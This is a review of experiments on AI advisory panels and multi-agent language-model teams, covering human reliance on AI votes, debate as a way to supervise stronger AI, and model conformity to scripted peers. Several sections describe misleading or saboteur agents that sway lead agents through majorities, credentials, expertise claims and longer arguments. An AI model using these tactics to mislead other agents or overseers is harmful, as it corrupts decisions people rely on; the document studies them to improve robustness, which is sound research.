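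Unanimous panels were more dangerous than the last column suggests. On the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel of five switched in 88% of cases and ended up right in 56%. The panel was therefore right in at most 68% of these disagreements (the 56% plus the 12% in which people kept their answer), whereas independent advisers who all agreed would have been right in about 97%. The trees had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably made the same mistakes. Participants who started with the correct answer kept it only 20% of the time when a unanimous panel was wrong, compared with 51% when a 4–1 majority was wrong.

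A single dissenter thus seems to protect people from a mistaken majority, although the experiment can't prove it. The researchers assigned panel sizes at random, but the votes depended on the case, and cases that split a panel differ from those that don't. They also gave another 88 people panels of three AIs with human faces, names and a chatty tone. These features made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the advice.

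### Why larger panels look more divided

Adding advisers makes the majority more reliable, but it also makes a unanimous answer rarer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, compare the two effects. They assume K independent advisers, each right with probability p, and speak of *visible dissent* when at least two advisers are on each side. With q = 1 − p, its probability is

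1 − q^(K−1)·(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)·(Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink towards zero as K grows, so dissent becomes almost certain however good the advisers are. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split on 61% of questions.

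Whether a split or a correct majority becomes certain faster depends on p. In a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the probability of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the probability of near-unanimity by roughly p. These factors are equal when 4pq = p², so p = 4q = 0.8. At 0.8 and above, a correct majority is more likely than a split at every panel size. Below 0.8, splits become more likely in large enough panels, which first happens with 6 advisers at 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75.

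Adding advisers improves the majority's accuracy on both sides of this boundary. A panel can also be split while its majority is correct, which happens on 89% of questions with 14 advisers at 0.7. The boundary matters because, below it, a user of a large panel will see disagreement more often than a correct majority.

The same panel of 14 shows why a split should sometimes lower trust. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right, with ties settled by a coin toss. This is an average over all possible votes, from 7–7, where the chance is 50%, to wide margins such as 10–4, where it is 99.4%. If the panel divides 8–6, six votes on each side cancel, leaving the same evidence as if only two advisers had been consulted and both agreed. The odds that the majority is right are then (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84.5%. A user who remained 93.8%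 confident after an 8–6 vote would be overconfident, although the majority's answer would still be more likely to be right.

Trust in a narrow majority should fall further if questions vary in difficulty. Sasahara and colleagues consider a mixture in which advisers are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the other half, so that the average is again 0.7. An 8–6 vote then almost always comes from a hard question, and Bayes' rule gives the majority a 52% chance of being right.

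Shared errors, by contrast, make a panel look more united than it should. In simulations with 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time and with fairly strongly correlated errors, the panel split on 63% of questions, compared with 95% if the advisers were independent. All 14 were wrong together on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million under independence. The votes on a single question can't reveal shared errors, so Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing a panel's observed rate of splits with the rate expected from independent advisers, after allowing for differences in difficulty and ability. Fewer splits than expected would be a warning of shared errors.

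All this describes what users see, and the paper has no data on how they react. It proposes comparing several displays, such as the individual verdicts, the verdicts with the margin and an estimated confidence, or a single reconciled answer with the full vote available on request. There is some evidence that disagreement can put people off good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) examined whether a second opinion from other people improves reliance on an AI, and Sasahara and colleagues interpret it as showing that second opinions help only if users don't see too many objections to correct AI answers.

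### Groups that share one AI adviser

A committee using AI often has many people and one adviser, the reverse of the panel experiments. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin, 2023) compared groups with individuals who used AI advice to predict reoffending. The groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, although they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. At least in this task, discussion was not a reliable check on the AI.

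A shared adviser can also make each member of a group more accurate while making their majority vote less accurate, by the same mechanism as copying a captain. Experiments on individuals give realistic values for calculating this effect. In the study by Tsuchiya and Baba, people were right 64% of the time alone, and the AI was right 70% of the time. People who disagreed with a single AI switched to its answer in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on the task. Suppose five such people share one AI adviser and vote, that they switch in half of their disagreements with it, and that their own errors are independent of one another's and of the AI's.

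| How the five people use the AI | Each person's accuracy | Majority or weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64% | 74.9% |
| All see its answer before voting | 67% | 72.7% |
| They vote first, and its answer then counts as one weighted vote | 64% | 78.1% |

Each person votes correctly with probability 0.82 when the AI is right and 0.32 when it is wrong, so the group is usually wrong when the AI is. With 15 people, the group's accuracy falls from 87% without the AI to 72% with it.

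The last row uses the same AI and the same people. Log-odds weighting gives the AI about one and a half times the weight of a person, so it decides the outcome only when the people split 3–2. These figures come from a model, and a real committee's errors would be less independent than the model assumes. But they show that the order of events can matter more than the quality of the adviser. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent, so groups may not notice the difference.

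### People and AI models as judges of debates

In *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. The judge can't simply defer to the more capable debater, because the two are equally capable and disagree. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and AI judges on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers recruited 507 people and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it.

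| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Group of people, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Group of people, confidence-weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
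| Gemma-3-4B (a small Google model), debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Human judges improved when they heard both sides of the debate, but not when they heard only one. Weighting their votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, but its lead over an equal vote was 2.8 points both before and after the debate, so accuracy rose by the same amount under both methods. The researchers obtained both voting results by regrouping individual judgments from other conditions. When groups of people actually talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%.

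People's confidence after a debate was a usable guide to their accuracy. Of the individual judgments that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61% were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A supervisor could use confidence to decide which judgments to trust, but would have to discard many, since a threshold of 85 left only 28% of them.

The title's contrast between humans and AI needs qualifying, because the AI judges in the table started far more accurate than the human ones and had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were still more accurate after the debate than any group of people. To make the starting points comparable, the researchers also told AI judges to hold true or false beliefs about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. A model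 that keeps a false belief it was told to hold may just be following the instruction, which is a different problem from a person's reluctance to change their mind. The evidence that debate helps people is therefore clearer than the evidence that it fails with AI judges, though the losses of small models like Gemma are a concern for anyone planning to automate the judging.

When a panel of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, had to reach a consensus after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. In panels of seven copies whose members did not have to agree, minority judges gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% of cases compared with 8.6%).

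Mixed panels of seven, drawn from five different models, showed the reverse (11.1% and 27.8%), and discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues credit diversity, but the mixed panels also differed in other ways. They included models that had responded better to debate than Claude Sonnet 4, and each judge had an invented personal background. A comparison with uniform panels of each of the five models would show how much of the gain came from the mixture.

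## Experiments on how language models respond to peers who claim authority

When AI judges in the minority changed their answers after a debate, they could have been responding to the other judges' arguments, to how many judges disagreed with them, or to both. Several experiments separate these influences by scripting the peers' answers. In the usual design, a model answers a question alone, then answers again after seeing answers that researchers wrote but presented as coming from peers. The researchers can vary how many peers agree, whether they are right and how reliable they are said to be, while keeping everything else the same.

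A *helpful revision* is a change from a wrong answer to the correct one. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the helpful revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct.

### Six peers who agree

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each saw the answers of six named peers, who gave no reasons. In some trials all six peers gave the correct answer, and in others all six gave the same wrong one. For comparison, some trials used mixed groups, in which three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

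| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Helpful revision, mixed peers | Helpful revision, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

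Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Overall, harmful revision rose by 47 percentage points when peers were unanimously wrong, while helpful revision rose by 19 points when they were unanimously right.

They also give two reasons why the comparison between the two rates is imperfect. A bare answer may be enough to make a model doubt itself, but it does little to help the model solve a question it got wrong. The rates also come from different questions, and those a model initially missed are probably harder.

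The mixed-group baseline is a further problem because the correct answer already has three votes and no other answer has more than one. This probably keeps harmful revision low and raises helpful revision in the baseline. Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, but its harmful revision rose by 91 points from this baseline and its helpful revision by only 43. For Mistral, however, right peers changed helpful revision more than wrong peers changed harmful revision. The results support the claim that unanimous peers can change a model's answer in either direction more strongly than the claim that errors are more persuasive than corrections.

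Whether such deference lowers accuracy depends on how often unanimous peers are right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time alone, its errors are independent of its peers' errors, and it never abandons a correct answer that all its peers share. At the combined rates in the table, unanimous peers raise its accuracy only if they are right more than about 74% of the time. If six independent peers, each right 60% of the time, agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right 92% of the time, and the model's accuracy rises to about 81%. If the six are copies of one another, they are right 60% of the time, and its accuracy falls to about 62%.

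Deference can also create correlated errors. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models switched 56.8% of their already wrong answers to that one. If several agents in a team did this, a later vote would count one mistake many times. Weighting the votes by confidence would barely help, because the models' confidence fell by only about half a point on a ten-point scale after a harmful revision towards unanimous peers.

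### Titles and credentials

Qu and colleagues repeated each condition with a title, such as "team leader" or "research director", next to one peer's name. In mixed groups, the title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered helpful revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the peers were unanimous, it raised both by only two to three percentage points.

In another test, between one and five of the six peers had titles and supported one answer, while the untitled peers supported another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models became more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer, by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. These figures overstate the effect of the titles, because each additional titled peer also added a vote for that answer. A five-to-one majority could have changed many answers without any titles.

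Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested credentials separately from the number of peers. They gave 12 open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) questions from nine tasks and kept, for each model, only the questions it answered correctly alone. The model then saw each of these questions in a new conversation, after seven scripted peers had given the same wrong answer. *Conformity*, the share of these questions on which the model adopted the peers' answer, averaged 13.3% when the peers had no labels.

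The researchers then described the peers as safety-audited or unaudited in one version, and as safety-aligned or unaligned in another. They also varied what they told the model about itself. In some trials, one of the seven peers dissented from the majority and gave the correct answer. The table shows average conformity across the two versions.

| Model's own credential | Wrong majority with credential | Same, with a correct dissenter who has the credential | Same, with a correct dissenter who lacks it | Wrong majority without credential |
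|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it | 23.5% | 20.6% | 35.8% | 2.9% |
| Not mentioned | 19.6% | 16.8% | 28.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks it | 18.9% | 16.5% | 23.8% | 11.8% |

A credential made a wrong majority more influential even when the researchers said nothing about the model's own standing. Yet passing a safety audit is little evidence that a system can answer a science question. Discounting a system described as "unaligned" is easier to justify, because such a system might deliberately mislead others.

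A correct dissenter without the credential raised conformity from 23.5% to 35.8% among models that supposedly had the credential themselves. A dissenter with the credential made no significant difference. If the models had ignored the dissenter without the credential, conformity should have stayed near 23.5%. They responded as if the dissenter's support for an answer were evidence against it, which is what a negative weight would imply. Alternatively, the contrast between the labels may have drawn more attention to the majority's credential.

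Even an arbitrary group label produced a weaker version of this effect. When the researchers assigned both the model and a wrong majority to "Group Blue", conformity was 16.4%, and adding a correct dissenter from "Group Green" raised it to 22.5%. Soffer and colleagues contrast this with Solomon Asch's experiments on people in the 1950s, in which one correct ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

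Because the majority was always wrong, the experiment can't show how peers' credentials affect whether a model corrects its own mistakes. A model that ignored all its peers would score perfectly in this experiment, but it would also miss every correction they offered, which would matter more if the majority were usually right.

### How much the set-up matters

The two experiments produced different results for some of the same models. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, when unlabeled peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B changed 95.5% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B changed 79.6%. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, neither model's average conformity exceeded 16.9%.

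The questions in the two papers overlapped only partly, and the conversations also differed. Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in view, asked the same question again and told the model that it could change its answer. Repeating the question might suggest to the model that its first answer was wrong. When all six peers said they were unsure, Llama still changed 44.0% of its answers, so much of its revision may have had little to do with deference. But Qwen changed only 7.4%, so repetition alone does not explain its result. Neither paper tests which difference matters, so a designer should not assume that a revision rate measured in one set-up will hold in another.

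Larger models were less susceptible in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, apparently because they were better at the tasks. With no labels and a unanimous wrong majority, conformity on eight of the nine tasks averaged 27.8% for the two smallest models and 7.1% for the four with at least 27 billion parameters. As the number of correct peers rose from zero to four, the larger models' conformity fell steadily to 0.3%. In the smallest models, it was still about 25% with two correct peers and fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven were correct. The smallest models seemed to follow the majority, while the larger ones responded to each additional correct answer.

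This gives some reason to expect more capable models to resist wrong peers better, but neither experiment included the leading commercial models of 2026. The published averages combine all 12 models, so they don't show that larger models resist credentials better.

Asking models to reason before answering made them defer less to both wrong and right peers. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, it lowered the rate of harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and the rate of helpful revision from 52.7% to 32.5% when they unanimously gave the right one. Asking the model to reconsider its answer afterwards lowered the same rates to 41.2% and 33.4%. All four relative reductions were between 36% and 43%, so the prompts mostly made models less willing to change their answers.

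The initial answers may explain part of this result. Models that reasoned from the start may have had harder mistakes left to correct, and their original reasoning remained in view when they answered again. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning also cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. They did not test whether it also reduced the effects of credentials.

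### Track records instead of labels

A peer's track record should be a better guide to reliability than a title, if the model uses the record and the peer stays as reliable as before. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions. Models saw five earlier questions with the peers' answers, then a new question that the peers had also answered. The record did not show which earlier answers were correct, so the models had to judge that themselves.

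The first experiments used two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained small models by *reinforcement learning*, which rewarded them for correct final answers. They then tested the models with the peers' roles swapped, and with both peers wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, including a version trained without peers.

| Situation | Maths, peers give answers only | Maths, peers give reasons | Coding, peers give answers only | Coding, peers give reasons |
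|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 64.9% | 64.9% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Peers behave as in the record | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Peers swap places | 62.2% | 81.1% | 67.6% | 89.2% |
| Both peers are wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% | 12.2% | 32.4% |

Swapping the peers lowered accuracy by at most 11 points and raised it in one case, so the model made little use of the record. It relied mainly on the current answers and any reasons the peers gave. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell far below that of the model trained without peers.

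Zhou and colleagues see this collapse as a lack of independence from peers. The training may have encouraged it. One of the two peers had always been right, so a model could earn rewards by choosing between their answers without solving the question. A team trained only with helpful colleagues might develop the same weakness.

To make models use the record, the researchers split the task into two steps. The model first saw only the earlier questions and summarised each peer's reliability. It then received the summary, the new question and the peers' new answers. In one version, it also had to name the most reliable peer in the first step, and training rewarded it for choosing correctly. For Qwen2.5-3B with peers who gave only answers, this version raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.1% in maths and from 75.7% to 89.2% in coding.

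The researchers then tested newer and larger models with four peers. One peer was always right, and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. The next table shows results on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test. The peers gave only their answers, and the model wrote its summary without having to name the best peer. Only Qwen received further training for these tests.

| Model | Alone | With peers, no record | With peers and record | With record, after a swap |
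|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

All four models did better with an accurate record, but after the swap, three of them did worse than they had alone. Gemini 3 Flash answered 96.7% of questions correctly when the reliable peer stayed reliable, but only 46.7% after the swap, far below its accuracy alone. Zhou and colleagues treat the fall as confirmation that their method works, because it shows that the model is using the record. It also shows how much accuracy a model can lose by deferring to a peer whose reliability has changed. For Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, the record would lower overall accuracy if the peers swapped places on more than about a quarter of questions.

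GPT-5-mini gained little from the record and lost little after the swap. The researchers suggest that it checked the trusted peer's answers against its own knowledge. This is plausible, but a model that largely ignored the record would give similar results.

Training on track records helped some models more than others. With the record, Qwen3-4B scored 82.2% before training and 85.6% after. The larger Qwen3-8B did worse with the record than without it before training (54.4% compared with 60.0%), but better afterwards (77.8% compared with 71.1%).

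Judging the record was also harder on difficult questions. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the trained Qwen models identified the reliable peer in 40–53% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified it in 85–93%. The models that most need help may therefore be the least able to identify reliable peers. An answer key for past questions would remove this difficulty, and a system could then convert the record directly into voting weights.

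Two other leading models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also gained from records when one peer was always right and the others were misleading. On MMLU-Pro, with peers that gave only answers, GPT-5.2 improved from 85.6% to 88.9% and Gemini 3 Pro from 91.1% to 97.8%. When the peers were four ordinary models, all trying to answer correctly, both did slightly worse with the record than without it. The strongest peer in that test was Gemini 3 Flash, whose answers could add little for a model of similar ability. The larger gains thus depended on having a peer that never made mistakes. The published swap results do not include GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

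### Lead agents that combine reports

Many multi-agent systems give the final decision to a lead agent, like the hub in the fact-checking team described earlier. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent an answer and a rationale from each of five peers, some of whom were told to argue for a wrong answer. The lead agents included small Qwen and Gemma models as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their tasks covered exam questions, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools.

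Most lead agents withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. With five, the accuracy of Google's Gemma3 12B fell below 10%. A lead agent designed to reason at length was similarly vulnerable. An equal vote would have the same weakness, since three peers who support the same wrong answer outvote the other two. A lead agent is supposed to improve on a vote by assessing the reports, but here it often failed to.

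Misleading peers also did more harm when they were more capable. A lead agent running the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 became less accurate when the 14-billion version wrote the misleading reports. With the roles reversed, the 14-billion version was more accurate than when it faced misleading copies of itself. Ko and colleagues call this an effect of perceived expertise, although the peers had no expert labels and the lead agent could judge them only by the quality of their arguments. Giving more weight to better arguments is usually sensible, but here the more capable peers were arguing for a wrong answer.

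In several tasks, misleading reports from the larger Qwen model harmed Qwen lead agents more than those from GPT-4o did. The researchers suspect that a similar style makes a report more persuasive. But the models may simply have shared the same misconceptions, as with the GPT-3.5 hub that agreed with its own copies.

A single misleading peer could lower a model's accuracy by writing a longer argument. When the peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on questions about stereotypes fell by about 3–4 percentage points. The larger model's accuracy fell by about 10 points on questions whose text gave enough information to answer, but by almost nothing on those where the correct response was that the text did not give enough. Longer arguments usually also contain more claims, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. In an equal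 vote, neither length nor the number of claims would matter, because each report would count as one vote.

The larger Qwen model answered exam questions less accurately when three misleading peers stressed their experience and credibility than when they argued neutrally. The smaller model did not become less accurate, perhaps because the majority had already influenced it as much as it could. Structured, logical arguments had a similar effect to claims of expertise. A lead agent that can follow sophisticated arguments may therefore also be easier to mislead with them.

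The shape of the network determines how far a false report can spread. Han and colleagues, cited by Qu and colleagues, found that a confident minority in a decentralised team can spread its wrong answer from agent to agent. A central agent can stop the spread by rejecting the false report, but if it accepts the report, the whole system gives the wrong answer. Ko and colleagues expect similar influences in chains of agents and in groups that vote without a leader, but they tested neither.

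A single persuasive but deceptive agent can sometimes mislead an entire group in a debate, according to a 2024 experiment by Alfonso Amayuelas and others that Zhou and colleagues cite. Saboteurs did little damage in the ranking teams that Pappu and colleagues studied, perhaps because those teams compromised. A multiple-choice question allows no compromise, so an agent that accepts a false report takes on the full error.

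## Experiments comparing teams of language models with their best member

Experiments with scripted peers show what can change one model's answer. Pappu and colleagues tested whether a whole team does better or worse than its strongest member, which those experiments don't show. They used the teams described at the start, in which four models discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. Each model also answered alone before the discussion.

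### Finding the expert and using the expert

A team can perform worse than its expert because it doesn't know who the expert is, or because it knows but doesn't make use of them. Pappu and colleagues measure the first problem by how much a team improves when told who the expert is, and the second by how much worse the informed team still does than the expert working alone.

Teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or both completed three ranking tasks from organisational psychology. Two tasks involved ranking 15 items to save, one after a crash on the moon and the other after a fire at sea. The third involved ranking four candidates for student president. To control who the expert was, the experimenters gave one member of each team the information behind the correct ranking. The error is the number of places each item in the team's ranking is from its correct position, added up over all items.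 Random rankings would have an average error of about 75 for 15 items and 5 for four candidates.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, not told who the expert is | Team, told | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Telling teams who the expert was made almost no difference on the survival tasks, so nearly all of the shortfall there came from failing to use the expert's knowledge. In the election task, it reduced the error by about 1.5 and left a gap of about 2, so failing to identify the expert and failing to use the expert's knowledge both contributed. Teams that weren't told who the expert was did worse than random in that task because the facts that all members shared pointed to the wrong candidates.

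The last column shows a test of whether discussion itself causes errors. Four experts did about as well together as one did alone, so Pappu and colleagues attribute the errors to unequal knowledge among team members. That seems right, but four members with identical information have little to disagree about, so discussion may have had little chance to cause errors.

The original prompt already told the other members to adopt the expert's whole ranking and to change it only for clearly stated reasons. An automated search found a prompt that reduced the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The new prompt worked by telling agents to copy the expert exactly, so Pappu and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in deliberation and not in the wording of the prompt. But the new prompt closed two-thirds of the gap between the team and the expert, so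 these models can defer if the instruction is strong enough.

### What the benchmark gaps measure

The researchers also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover broad exam questions (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), short factual questions (SimpleQA), very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and mathematics (MATH-500).

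| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, not told | Team, told | Best single model | Ideal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's main result is that teams that were not told who the expert was fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of ideal selection, which is correct whenever at least one member is right. The paper's conclusion gives the same range for teams that were told who the expert was, but the table shows 3.7% to 24.2% for those teams.

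The uninformed teams scored only slightly below their best member on four benchmarks. With 100 questions, a score of 76% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger on MATH-500, where the team scored 63% and its best member 73.5%. Two of the other members were right less than 40% of the time, so weighting all members equally was likely to lower the team's accuracy.

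Informed teams beat the best single model on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, but the researchers chose the expert for each question using the answer key, which no real team would have. The researchers named a member who was right whenever there was one, so a team could have matched ideal selection by always copying the named expert. The SimpleQA prompt even described the expert's answer as known to be correct. A more realistic test would name the model with the best record on similar questions.

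The benchmark results also give less support to the claim that using the expert is the main difficulty. Naming the expert added 7 points on GPQA and left a gap of 5.8. It added 9 points on SimpleQA and left 2.3, and added 12 on MATH-500 and left 4. By the paper's method, finding the expert was the larger problem on these three of the five benchmarks. For some questions it may be impossible, because a member who is right by luck shows no expertise for the others to recognise.

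### Compromise, team size and a saboteur

To find out why informed teams ignored their experts on the ranking tasks, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify the turns in about 30 conversations per task. It marked turns in which non-experts deferred to the expert or proposed a compromise, and turns in which experts held their position or gave way. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

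In the moon task, teams whose members compromised more fell further behind their expert (r = 0.55), and teams whose members yielded more came closer (r = −0.44). The correlations were stronger in the election task, at 0.69 and −0.68. Teams also did worse when the expert gave way. None of these relationships was statistically significant in the sea task.

These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. If the others start out far from the expert's ranking, they have more to compromise about and further to move to reach that ranking. The prompt that required copying reduced the error, which strengthens the case for a causal effect, but that prompt changed several things at once. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not compare the models with versions that lacked this training.

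Teams had two, four or eight members, and larger teams fell further behind their expert on all three tasks. Each team had only one expert, however, so the expert's share of the membership fell from a half in teams of two to an eighth in teams of eight. The experiment shows that adding uninformed members dilutes an expert's influence, but not that larger teams do worse when the new members are also well informed.

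Pappu and colleagues suspect that the same dilution explains why a saboteur pushing the worst possible ranking did so little harm in the test described earlier. They therefore propose that using expertise trades off against resisting manipulation.

Simple averaging would not have protected the teams from a saboteur in this way. Suppose an item belongs in first place and three members put it fourth. An expert who puts it first moves the average to 3.25, but a saboteur who puts it fifteenth moves it to 6.75. Because the saboteur's ranking is more extreme, it would hurt the average more than the expert's ranking would help. The teams probably discounted the saboteur's ranking because it was absurd, or outvoted it at the end.

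The test was also small, with three runs per condition, and easy to pass, because the saboteur was not labelled as an expert and pushed the ranking that was easiest to recognise as wrong. These teams had no expert, so the experiment did not test the trade-off. Testing it would require teams with both an expert and a subtler saboteur, with some teams told to trust the saboteur.

### Debate or a plain vote

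Many debate systems use several copies of one model, so no member is an expert. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of these systems' benefit comes from debate and how much from counting several answers. They tested teams of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks. Some teams voted immediately, and others debated for two, three or five rounds before answering.

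| Method | Qwen, average accuracy | Llama, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of nine debate settings | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst of nine debate settings | 65.5% | 56.7% |

The immediate vote had the highest average accuracy for both models. In the worst settings, a central agent combined the others' answers in each round, which made the teams less accurate than one agent alone. But much of voting's advantage over the best form of debate comes from one benchmark. On simple arithmetic, Qwen teams scored 99% by voting and 76% in the debate setting with the highest average. Without that benchmark, Qwen teams would average about 73% with either method, and Llama teams would still score about two points higher by voting.

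Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents treat each answer they receive as one more piece of evidence. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After a round of debate, the agent adds the answers it has just received to its counts.

Suppose five agents each have a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, three of the five answers in the next round are right and two are wrong. Adding these to each agent's counts gives 6 and 4, which keeps the chance at 60%. If four answers are right, the chance rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%, but the average over all possible rounds stays at 60%. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*. The proof requires each agent's belief in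 the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, which is true of identical agents who all hear one another.

The effect on the team can be worse than this effect on individual agents. In the example, one round of debate lowers the accuracy of a majority vote from 68.3% to 66.7%, because all five agents have heard the same answers and are more likely to make the same mistakes.

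The crucial assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. If arguments for correct answers persuade more often than arguments for wrong ones, accuracy should rise during the debate. Choi and colleagues found that agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat on their benchmarks, which suggests that arguments for correct answers were not much more persuasive. When they stopped agents from abandoning correct answers, the Qwen teams' average rose to 82–84%, but this requires knowing the correct answers.

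They also tested two rules that a real system could use. One has agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority, and the other has them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. These rules improved the debates, but the best average, 76.3%, was no higher than that of the immediate vote.

In Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams, by contrast, discussion beat an immediate vote on all five benchmarks. The most likely reason is that the members differed in ability, so the weaker ones could learn from the stronger ones. Counting answers alone can't easily explain this gain, because Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the group's collective belief stays level on average even when agents differ. Voting was also at a disadvantage on Humanity's Last Exam, where the four models often gave four different answers and none was the most common.

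Giving copies of one model different roles produced mixed results. On medical questions, teams that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored up to 84.2% after debate, compared with 82.4% by voting. On school mathematics, teams with assigned roles scored at most 89.0% after debate, compared with 93.7% by voting.

### One model with the same amount of computation

A debate uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison should give a single model the same amount. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. They first compared each method with one model reasoning step by step. Each method did significantly better than the single model in at most 14% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, even though each debate called a model about six times.

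Debate did worse still against *self-consistency*, which asks one model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This is the same as a vote without debate among copies of a model. With GPT-4o mini, self-consistency beat all five debate methods on five of the seven benchmarks where it could be used. All five debate methods improved when the agents could use different models, which fits the better results of discussion in mixed teams.

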